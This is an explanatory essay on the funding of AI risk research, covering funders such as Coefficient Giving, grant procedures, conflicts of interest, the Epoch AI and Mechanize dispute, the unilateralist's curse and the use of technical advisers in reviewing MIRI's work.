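# Due diligence and personal ties in the funding of AI risk research

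## Who pays for research on AI risk, and how a grant is decided

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it, and how to prevent that. Some work at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Most of the others work at nonprofit institutes, at universities or in small independent teams, and a few funders pay for most of their work.

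The people who decide on those grants often know the recipients as former colleagues, friends or relatives. Such a relationship between someone at a funder and someone in the field it funds is a network tie. Ties help a funder learn who does good work, but they can also create a conflict of interest, in which a private interest or relationship could improperly influence an official judgement, whether or not it does. The usual protection is due diligence, the checks each side makes on the other's record, finances, ties and likely effects before giving or accepting money.

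### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and choose the grants. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training new people) in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

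Pooled funds collect money from many donors and let a small team pick the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund did this for individuals and very young projects. EA Funds, which housed it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each. The fund's managers closed it in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give, but it also runs pooled funds. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* is much larger than its *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which is open to anyone and now closing. The private fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, while the open one granted about $3.5 million in four years from more than 2,000 donors.

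Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recruits a panel to evaluate applications and combines the panel's scores with Tallinn's trust in each member. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve evaluators for that year's round, three of them anonymous.

The British government funds research on AI risk through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, has about £66 million a year. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers. The project's £27 million fund includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its other backers include Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

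AI companies also fund this research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, explaining in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some research belongs outside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay jointly, with Jaan Tallinn and several foundations, into the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has started giving too, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold shares that could fund far larger donations.

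The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders from mid-2026, supplies estimates where the funders have published none.

| Funder | Who chooses the grants | 2025 | 2026 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | Its staff, with the donors they advise | Over $60 million | About $350 million expected | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
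| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A panel, for Jaan Tallinn | $34 million | $20–40 million expected | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers from the field | About $3 million | Closed | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a board | Opened in July | £27 million in first awards | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own small team | Nothing | About $250 million expected | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
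| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum | Over $10 million in all since 2023 | | Frontier Model Forum |

Any total is rough because funders give to one another's programmes, so some of the money is counted twice. The *Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding closer to $400 million, which would be about 70% of what the listed funders gave that year. Its expected share for 2026 is a little over half. Longview's 2026 figure is the least certain because it comes from doubling the first six months. An applicant who needs a large sum and fails to convince Coefficient Giving still has few other funders to approach.

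### From first conversation to renewal

In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to date, giving $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant pays for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Coefficient Giving's public *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps such a grant usually goes through.

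A grant generally starts with the funder, and open calls for proposals are occasional. A grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends a decision, finds a promising person or team, has a first conversation, and writes a short note for a manager or other senior colleague. Personal ties can therefore matter before anyone has written a proposal, since investigators will tend to hear about their acquaintances sooner than about strangers. Other funders are more open to applications. EA Funds aims to accept them from anyone at any time, reasoning that this turns up projects nobody would have thought to ask for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has an open form, but it guarantees consideration only if a "speculator" first approves an advance grant for the application. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators.

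If the senior colleague agrees, the investigator asks for a detailed plan, the difficulties the team expects, and what the team would do with more or less money. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months, but Resolution's took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, had approval for an initial $10 million towards a new institute 12 days after first talking to the funder.

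Those dates don't prove carelessness, and a famous applicant needs less research. But an investigator with twelve days has to rely on what people already think of the applicant, so ties probably count for more when investigations are shorter. Ties are most direct when the investigator is the applicant's friend, partner, former employee or student. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list such relationships, and the legal team can then ask for an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw from the decision.

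Coefficient Giving's published process has no separate stage for outside advice. An investigator may consult a technical adviser, a researcher who judges the quality or relevance of work that the funder's own staff cannot assess. The Alignment Project made this a formal step. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won awards. On a narrow subject, though, a good adviser is quite likely to be the applicant's co-author, rival or former supervisor.

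Two evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million in that round. Their group of six evaluators accounted for only $46,000 of it, and a separate group of three accounted for the rest. However, evaluators also adjust their scores in discussion with each other, so the split does not rule out influence.

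The investigator then writes a fuller case for approval, and the approvers usually decide within a week or two. Approvers can have ties of their own, and they rely largely on the investigator's description of the applicant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reduced the number of approvers, so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It did this to move decisions closer to the staff who know most about the applicant. Some senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

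Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation. That body carries out legal due diligence and formally makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this point have been paid, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. So this step can catch a legal obstacle, but it is not a reliable way to catch a favour to a friend. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

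Checks after payment are fairly light. Most grantees don't have to submit a written report. The investigator gets in touch every six months or so and looks at the work again when the grant is about to run out. Resolution's terms are tighter, because $52 million of its $160 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. A renewal investigation can be faster than the first one, and by then the investigator may have been friendly with the grantee for years and have a stake in the original choice looking wise. Renewals can also be large. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four years. Resolution will pass some of its grant on to other researchers, and its own staff's ties will then matter too.

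### A small field with two research communities

When Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI safety in 2015, there was very little to fund. MIRI had taken in $1.2 million the year before, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about £700,000 a year. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists were involved.

The people involved already knew each other. Staff of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, had been talking to MIRI since 2011. That year they also talked to Tallinn, a major MIRI donor who later co-founded two more risk organisations. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, met MIRI to discuss strategy, bringing two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and the Associated Press noted in a November 2026 story on KSL that Moskovitz was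 an early investor in it. Luke Muehlhauser, once MIRI's executive director, was a GiveWell analyst by 2015 and later led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance. In 2026 he was one of the two investigators for the Epoch AI renewal.

Open Philanthropy also had hardly anyone else to ask. It observed in its first long survey of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with real expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Its staff relied partly on a conversation with Amodei even to judge how eminent the signatories of an open letter on AI were.

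The field's small size explains the early personal ties better than the present ones, now that a single call can draw applications from 466 institutions. Some funders have kept ties on purpose. Caleb Parikh, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, argues in *Closing the LTFF* that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about a field, and that the fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for. Evaluators chosen this way will know the applicants.

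Around 2015 the possible grantees belonged to two communities that did not get on especially well. Mainstream machine learning researchers, at universities and in company laboratories, built and tested systems. The other community was made up of AI risk organisations, the older of which had started from the dangers of machines that did not yet exist. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, worked on the mathematics of how such a machine might reason. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI far cleverer than people could pursue a badly chosen goal to the point of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was newer and did more outreach than research.

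Part of the strain was a matter of style. MIRI's papers used more formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning researchers were used to, so they had little reason to read them as contributions to their own subject. Part of it was a feeling on the risk side that nobody was listening. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, complained that many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the actual worry was a machine that faithfully carries out a badly specified instruction. Open Philanthropy agreed with Russell and found the sceptics' case largely unconvincing. (It had been in conversation with MIRI for years by then, and a sceptical computer scientist would no doubt have told the story differently.)

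Relations began to improve in 2015. The Future of Life Institute held a conference, published an open letter that many prominent machine learning researchers signed, and offered $10 million of Elon Musk's money for research. It received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy could not tell how many of the signatories accepted the argument about losing control of AI. It still wanted to work with both communities, and in 2016 it argued that being close to both would help it avoid doing harm.

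### Checks in both directions

Funders often use "due diligence" in a narrow sense. Longview Philanthropy looks at how a grantee governs itself, confirms its registration with the relevant regulator, and asks about big changes ahead. Coefficient Giving's Grants team does similar work on every grant. In the broader sense, due diligence also includes the weeks an investigator spends asking about a team's plans and record, which require most of the judgement.

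Grantees also have reason to check donors. Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading backer of effective altruism, the movement to give where money does the most good, from which much of this field's funding comes. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for cryptocurrency fraud. A charity that accepts money from someone like that may face a demand to return it, and may lose some of its reputation either way. Money from an honest donor can also raise questions about the recipient's independence. The UK AI Security Institute tests the models of frontier AI companies, and it has accepted £5.6 million from one of them, OpenAI, for the Alignment Project. The gift pays for outside research and there is no sign that it has softened any test, but a recipient in that position has to consider the risk to its independence before accepting.

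## Whether ties to researchers prevent harmful grants

A funder can check fairly easily whether an applicant is solvent and registered as a charity, but it is harder to check whether the work would make things worse even if done well and in good faith. A grant is harmful if it leaves the funder further from its goal than if it had kept the money. By that definition, a grant that merely fails is not harmful. A funder that pays $1 million for papers nobody reads has wasted the money but has not increased the danger from AI.

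In a May 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued that people working on AI risk could easily do harm by accident, and that being well connected was one of the best protections. Conflict-of-interest policies, by contrast, treat such ties as a problem to manage. Coefficient Giving still publishes the post.

### How a grant can do harm

Karnofsky worried a lot about alarmist publicity. If someone used a grant to warn the public about AI, newspapers could exaggerate the warning and a government could respond with a bad law. Even if no law passed, researchers who feared one might become unwilling to discuss the risks at all. Karnofsky believed that publicity had already done some damage of this kind. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be counterproductive, because it would slow systems that did a lot of good at little risk, or drive research underground or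 abroad. He also thought grants for policy work gave people whose job was to think about the misuse of AI a reason to attract as much attention to it as they could.

Weak research can also do harm by discrediting the subject. A busy machine learning researcher who reads one bad paper on AI risk may well not read another. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers' advice and support before encouraging any particular line of work, though he admitted that they have very little time.

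Research that speeds up AI capabilities is also harmful if safety work needs time to catch up. Safety research can contribute to this because it overlaps with ordinary AI research. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's grants in the field, Dewey (2017) praised a joint project by the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind in which an AI system learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. Companies later used that method to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the project, but a careful funder would have been glad to support work of this kind.

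Grants can also crowd out better work. A rich new institute may hire away the two people who made a smaller one good, or other donors may not fund a problem because they assume a large funder already does. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI risk grants, saw few other funders entering the field, so there were few to discourage. Crowding out is more likely now because the supply of experienced researchers can't grow as fast as Coefficient Giving's spending has.

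Avoiding one of these harms can make another more likely. A funder that stays away from publicity and backs only work that leading researchers respect will end up funding projects close to mainstream machine learning, where success is most likely to make AI more capable.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to tell whether a grant has sped up AI. That April, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the forecasting institute Epoch AI, announced a startup, Mechanize, with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. Mechanize builds tests, training data and simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise jobs, and aims to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company measured its potential market by what all the world's workers earn, about $60 trillion a year.

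Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch since 2022 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It recommended $1.96 million that year, about $7.1 million in two grants the year after, and later another $4.1 million to cover two years. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates this last grant to February 2025, two months before the launch, but Epoch AI's own list of funders dates it to April 2024.

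Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics had precedents in mind. In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, posted the day after the announcement, Jeroen W feared a repeat of Anthropic, another company whose founders had connections to effective altruism and which ended up adding to AI capabilities.

Chris Leong's criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum matters more to funders. He argued that an institute that forecasts AI needs staff who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or its forecasts will lean one way. Outside researchers also need to be able to talk freely to those staff. Neither is possible unless the less worried staff refrain from using what they learn to profit from faster AI. Leong said the founders had burned a commons, meaning they had destroyed trust that other institutes also relied on.

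Barnett denied any misuse of philanthropic money. He said Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. He also rejected the assumption that speeding up AI is harmful. When Leong later objected that the company was trying to automate software engineering directly, Barnett replied that he thought a runaway loop of AI improving its own software was unlikely. He added that he would think the work good even if he expected such a loop, because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people now alive, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them.

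That October, the founders gave a fuller defence in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They also argued that societies can give up a technology when they have a good substitute, as with nuclear power, but rarely give up one that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage, as with nuclear weapons. On their view, full automation would bring such an advantage, so someone will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

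Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. A simpler objection is that Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and delay is what many of their critics want. Whether it is good to hasten automation therefore depends on whether earlier is better, and the telephone has no bearing on that. The founders argue separately that earlier is better, citing mainly the cures and wealth they expect from automation, and this is where they and their critics disagree.

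It is hard to attribute much of Mechanize's effect, whatever that turns out to be, to the grants, which paid for research on AI trends. The founders probably gained experience and reputation from them, some of which they could have gained elsewhere. Demand for Mechanize's product would also have existed without the grants. Simulated environments have become central to how frontier AI companies train models, as Barber and Denain wrote in Epoch's newsletter. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. A market that size will attract other suppliers if Mechanize fails, but it also suggests that a very good supplier could make some difference to how quickly models improve.

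Closer ties between Open Philanthropy and Epoch would probably not have helped much. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for years, so the funder could learn his views without a friend at Epoch, but it still had to decide whether it objected to them. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes the institute as neutral towards any agenda, and a funder that wants neutral forecasts can hardly insist that the forecasters share its fears. One commenter argued to Leong that an institute that hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon will produce forecasts that repeat what its staff already believed. Another replied that the choice is less stark, because some people doubt that advanced AI is close and still don't want to hurry it.

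Leong also expected that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, but any difficulty was brief. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising more than $10 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it two grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving renewed its own support that year, evidently judging that the value of Epoch's work outweighed any harm its former staff might do.

### Karnofsky's argument for ties

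Karnofsky did not set out his argument as a list, but it has four steps:

1. People who try to reduce the risks of AI can easily do harm by accident.
2. Much of that harm comes from misjudging how AI researchers will react.
3. People who are close to both the leading researchers and the risk organisations can see those reactions coming.
4. Open Philanthropy was close to both.

He concluded that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to work on AI risk without doing damage.

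The claim that it is easy to do harm by accident has held up well. In the project on learning from human ratings, for example, able people did good safety research, and companies then used the result to build much more useful products. Whether that was harmful on balance is debatable, but few people in 2017 could have predicted how large the commercial effect would be.

The claim about researchers' reactions is weaker. Karnofsky gave two examples of accidental harm. The claim fits the first, unsound research, which puts leading researchers off the subject. The second, publicity, may also make researchers hostile, but it does much of its damage through journalists and legislators, whose reactions a computer scientist may predict no better than anyone else. Neither example was about speeding up AI, where researchers' reactions can mislead a funder. A grant that makes AI systems work better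 will tend to please the people who build them, so a funder could predict their response perfectly and still make a harmful grant.

Ties do seem to help with the narrower problem of not annoying researchers. By 2017 Dewey had found it easier than expected to explain Open Philanthropy's interests to academics and to find research that both sides thought worthwhile. Open Philanthropy had also held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, and he was pleased with how quickly they took up the problems. It is hard to say how much the ties contributed, because there was no similar funder without them for comparison and the whole field was becoming more respectable in those years.

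The evidence that Open Philanthropy had both kinds of tie was uneven. Dewey had worked at two of the risk organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at a third, MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff were also well connected in effective altruism. In machine learning, some of the staff had strong relationships with several researchers at leading institutions, and Dewey had met others through the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. But Open Philanthropy was only "within a couple of degrees of separation" from many of the leading researchers it wanted to reach, and that can mean the friend of a friend. Such a tie is enough to get a meeting, but probably not enough for someone to tell a funder that its main idea is foolish.

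### Information or agreement

In the months before the post, Open Philanthropy approached AI and machine learning researchers with whom it had no strong relationship, and especially sought out sceptics. It asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. About three-quarters of them were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

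The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals, although Karnofsky warned that this did not mean they would endorse everything. He reported that the conversations made the staff slightly more confident in their plans. But they had spoken to only "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, and a few prominent people they suspected were very sceptical had declined to talk.

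Those refusals could matter a lot in so small a sample. If "a couple" means two, then 8% of the 25 researchers who talked were strong sceptics. If all ten who refused were also strong sceptics, the figure would be 12 out of 35, or about a third. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since some of the ten may have just been busy. A third would have been a reason to expect more hostility than the 25 conversations suggested, though it would not show that the sceptics were right.

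Most of the people consulted had also not spent much time on the question, so their support was weak evidence that the risks were real. It was better evidence of how researchers would respond to a funder that took the risks seriously, which was what the argument for ties depended on. Even that evidence should be treated with some caution, because academics have a reason to be agreeable when they talk to a foundation about a subject it plans to fund.

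Karnofsky listed among his reservations the risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its belief that the cause was important. He did not consider this risk a decisive objection, but he did not claim to have eliminated it. The consultation could only partly address it, since the people whose judgement was in question also interpreted the 25 conversations.

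Open Philanthropy also passed its own opinions on to researchers through these relationships. Dewey described its approach to academic grants as personal, hands-on and "relationship-based", and explained that its interests were unusual and hard to communicate. It made planning grants to some professors so that its staff would have time to talk with them about what they might work on. This is a sensible way to start a new field, but if a funder spends a year explaining a problem to a professor and then asks whether the problem is important, it should not treat a yes as an independent opinion. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and by 2017 it had also made a grant to OpenAI, so those relationships were not simply a source of advice.

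Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* later offered a partial reply to the echo-chamber worry. According to its introduction, the organisation has no institutional view on AI, and both staff and grantees often disagree. Tom Davidson's study of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth gives this some support, since it links to reviews by economists and includes exchanges with the sceptical ones. Still, the collection is by people who chose to spend years at an organisation that funds work to reduce AI risk. They may well disagree about when advanced AI will arrive or how likely it is to turn against people, but few of them doubt that the subject deserves large sums of money. Arguments among them will catch some mistakes, but are unlikely to correct that shared belief if it is wrong.

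In 2016, Open Philanthropy's ties were weakest in policy, where it would have needed them to predict a bad law. Karnofsky's account of whom to know lists leading AI researchers and the people most focused on long-term risks, but not people who write or enforce regulations, though premature regulation was one of his main fears. He did want institutions with policy expertise to take up the subject. A year later, Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field of AI strategy or where to find people with the right skills. By then it was talking to government groups and think tanks and making some experimental grants.

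### Which harms turned out to matter

Karnofsky had feared that researchers might turn against AI risk research, but they did not. One sign of this is the large number of applicants to the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy's care may have helped, or AI may have improved so much that researchers took the risks more seriously on their own. Both could be true, and it is hard to distinguish a harm that was prevented from one that would never have happened.

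The fear of bad regulation is harder to judge. A law that slows AI down does harm if the systems are safe, but may do a lot of good if they are dangerous. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that the systems of the time posed few risks, so he counted slower development among the likely harms of regulation. Nine years later, Elmore and others attacked the founders of Mechanize for trying to speed up development. The two positions are consistent if AI had become more dangerous in between. But a funder that took its idea of harm from the 2016 post would have looked mainly for alarmism and bad research, and would have had less reason to ask whether its grantees might speed AI up.

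Ties to leading researchers are an especially poor guard against grants that do harm by advancing AI capabilities. Many of those researchers work for companies that compete to build more capable systems, or may want to later. They can often help a funder judge whether a project would advance capabilities, but their employers have an interest in the separate question of whether that would be bad.

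### The unilateralist's curse

A related problem arises when any of several funders can pay for a project alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the general case, in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good. The one who acts will tend to be the one with the most favourable estimate, which is probably too high. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if nobody in it is selfish or generally over-optimistic.

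Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction valued the item at less. One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

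Grants fit the pattern closely, because an applicant can still go to a fifth funder after four have said no. Suppose a grant would do harm and has a true value of −1, where zero means it makes no difference. Each funder's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A funder approves the grant if its estimate is above zero.

A single funder makes this mistake when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five equally careful funders decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one of them funds the harmful grant 58% of the time.

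Now suppose the five share their estimates and act on the average. Their independent errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for a single estimate. The average is above zero only about 1% of the time. This is the argument for consultation, and it holds even if none of the five is an especially good judge.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Funders who read the same essays and consult the same friends will tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two funders' errors is 0.5, as it would be if half the variance of each error came from a source they all shared, the variance of the average is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.77. The five would then approve the harmful grant about 10% of the time.

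| How the five funders decide | Harmful grant goes ahead: independent errors | Harmful grant goes ahead: errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can pay | 58% | 41% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 10% |

Shared opinions make the curse somewhat milder, because funders who think alike include fewer outliers, but they also remove most of the benefit of consulting others. The average of a hundred estimates whose errors correlate at 0.5 would still be wrong about 8% of the time, roughly as often as the average of two independent estimates. A funder in Karnofsky's position who had already spoken to several like-minded advisers would probably have learned more from one of the sceptics who declined to meet than from a dozen more friends.

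The figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real correlation among AI risk funders or the true value of a real grant. They also treat funders as equals, but a very large project may have only one possible funder, Coefficient Giving. The curse hardly applies there, though there may be nobody to correct that funder's mistakes. It applies more to small grants, which many funders can afford. It could also apply inside a single organisation if several staff members can each approve small grants without the others' agreement.

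Giving every funder a veto would not solve the problem. If all five had to approve a good project worth +1, at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They suggest that people in such a situation share their information, defer to a majority vote or an existing institution, or demand a better case before acting alone. People can do the last of these without meeting. In a version of the paper's model where the true values of possible projects are spread around zero, each of two people able to act should do so only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

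*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape the unilateralist's curse, contrary to the common impression that it afflicts any group. That is right in principle, but the adjustment usually requires a rough idea of how many others could have acted. A funder can partly estimate this number by asking an applicant who else has considered the project and why they refused. If five funders refused but all relied on the same adviser, it should count their refusals as closer to one.

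The harder objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this about the past. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures towards conformity may have been strong enough in the past to need some counterweight.

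AI risk research began when a few donors backed work that most machine learning researchers ignored or disliked. In the early 2000s, those researchers would probably have voted against giving MIRI any money. If the early donors were right, that vote would have blocked a good grant, and the researchers' agreement would have been a poor reason to trust the vote.

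## How funders use technical advisers

A funder that cannot judge a piece of research has to ask someone who can, but in a small field the people who understand the work best usually have a stake in it. A co-author may be too generous, and someone who has spent years on a competing idea may be too harsh. Outsiders usually have less at stake, but they may need weeks to understand the problem and still misjudge which results matter.

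Funders of AI risk research have used technical advisers in different ways. Open Philanthropy first put an adviser on another organisation's selection panel, and a year later it commissioned written reviews. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several advisers each direct part of the money.

### A seat on the panel

Elon Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute paid for most of a 2015 competition for research on safe AI. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, largely because it hoped to take part in choosing the winners. Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel.

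Near the end of the first of two rounds, the institute let Open Philanthropy comment on which proposals should go forward. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that those 10 would have failed without him. Four of them won grants, four lost in the second round, and the other two either lost or withdrew. The competition funded 37 projects in all, so Amodei's support may have decided about one in nine of the grants.

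Open Philanthropy read this as a sign that his presence had helped, which is somewhat reasonable. A first round is quick and can reject good proposals that are hard to appreciate. If the proposals an expert rescues then survive a closer look, the expert has probably noticed something that others missed.

But the closer look was not independent, because Amodei was on the panel, and colleagues who had heard him argue for a proposal may have been well disposed to it. Even an independent panel's approval would only have meant that more reviewers liked the proposals, and the money was meant to produce useful research. Comparing what those four projects produced with what the others produced would have been more informative. Open Philanthropy did look at first-year reports from eight projects that had been below the funding line before it decided to contribute, and judged that six had gone fairly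 well and two had made less progress than expected. It said only that it had no confident sense of the likely impact of the four projects Amodei had helped.

The people who assessed Amodei's contribution had also been involved in the competition. Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for it and had helped with budgets, and Daniel Dewey had helped the institute run it before joining Open Philanthropy. After the panel's meetings, both thought Amodei had been valuable. Their judgment carries some weight because they had watched him work, but they were also partly assessing a project they had worked on themselves. The money had also supported a workshop run by Jacob Steinhardt, another of the funder's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy listed the workshop among the good results and disclosed the connection.

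The advisers also helped in ways unrelated to choosing whom to fund. They learned that the rules on overhead costs confused applicants and that some applicants were uneasy about who sat on the panel, and Lempel passed this on to the institute. Researchers tell a colleague such things more readily than they tell a foundation, and an adviser who only passes on complaints has little opportunity to favour a friend.

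### Commissioned reviews of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose research was unusually hard to assess. Little of it fitted an established academic subject. Most of the work under review was about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. One paper was about how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

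MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers to review them: Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers.

The outside academics and the advisers got different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described them. The academics were to say whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of the technical problem. They did not have to say anything about AI risk. The advisers were to judge how far each result advanced MIRI's own programme, leaving aside whether the programme was a good one, and then how much AI risk would fall with more work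 of this kind. This split was sensible because it let people with no stake in the field check the mathematics and had the advisers judge the results separately from the whole approach.

Beckstead also asked Nate Soares, MIRI's director, to predict the reviews before anyone had seen them.

| Result | Advisers' reviews | Outside reviews | Soares's chance of "good" from an outside reviewer | Reviewers' opinion |
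|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 2 | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (a draft) | 2 | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2 | 2 | 8% | Unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Christiano and Dewey | None | None given | Too early to judge |

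(The outside reviews add up to seven, although Open Philanthropy commissioned eight people.)

Christiano had a conflict of interest because he had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by its newer staff, partly to see what another new hire might contribute and partly because Christiano might have worked on some of the older papers. This kept him from reviewing his own research, but he still reviewed work by his former collaborators. He and Dewey, a former MIRI research associate, had the closest ties to MIRI of all the reviewers. They were also the only ones to review logical induction, which MIRI thought was its best recent result, because MIRI had asked for secrecy until it was ready to publish.

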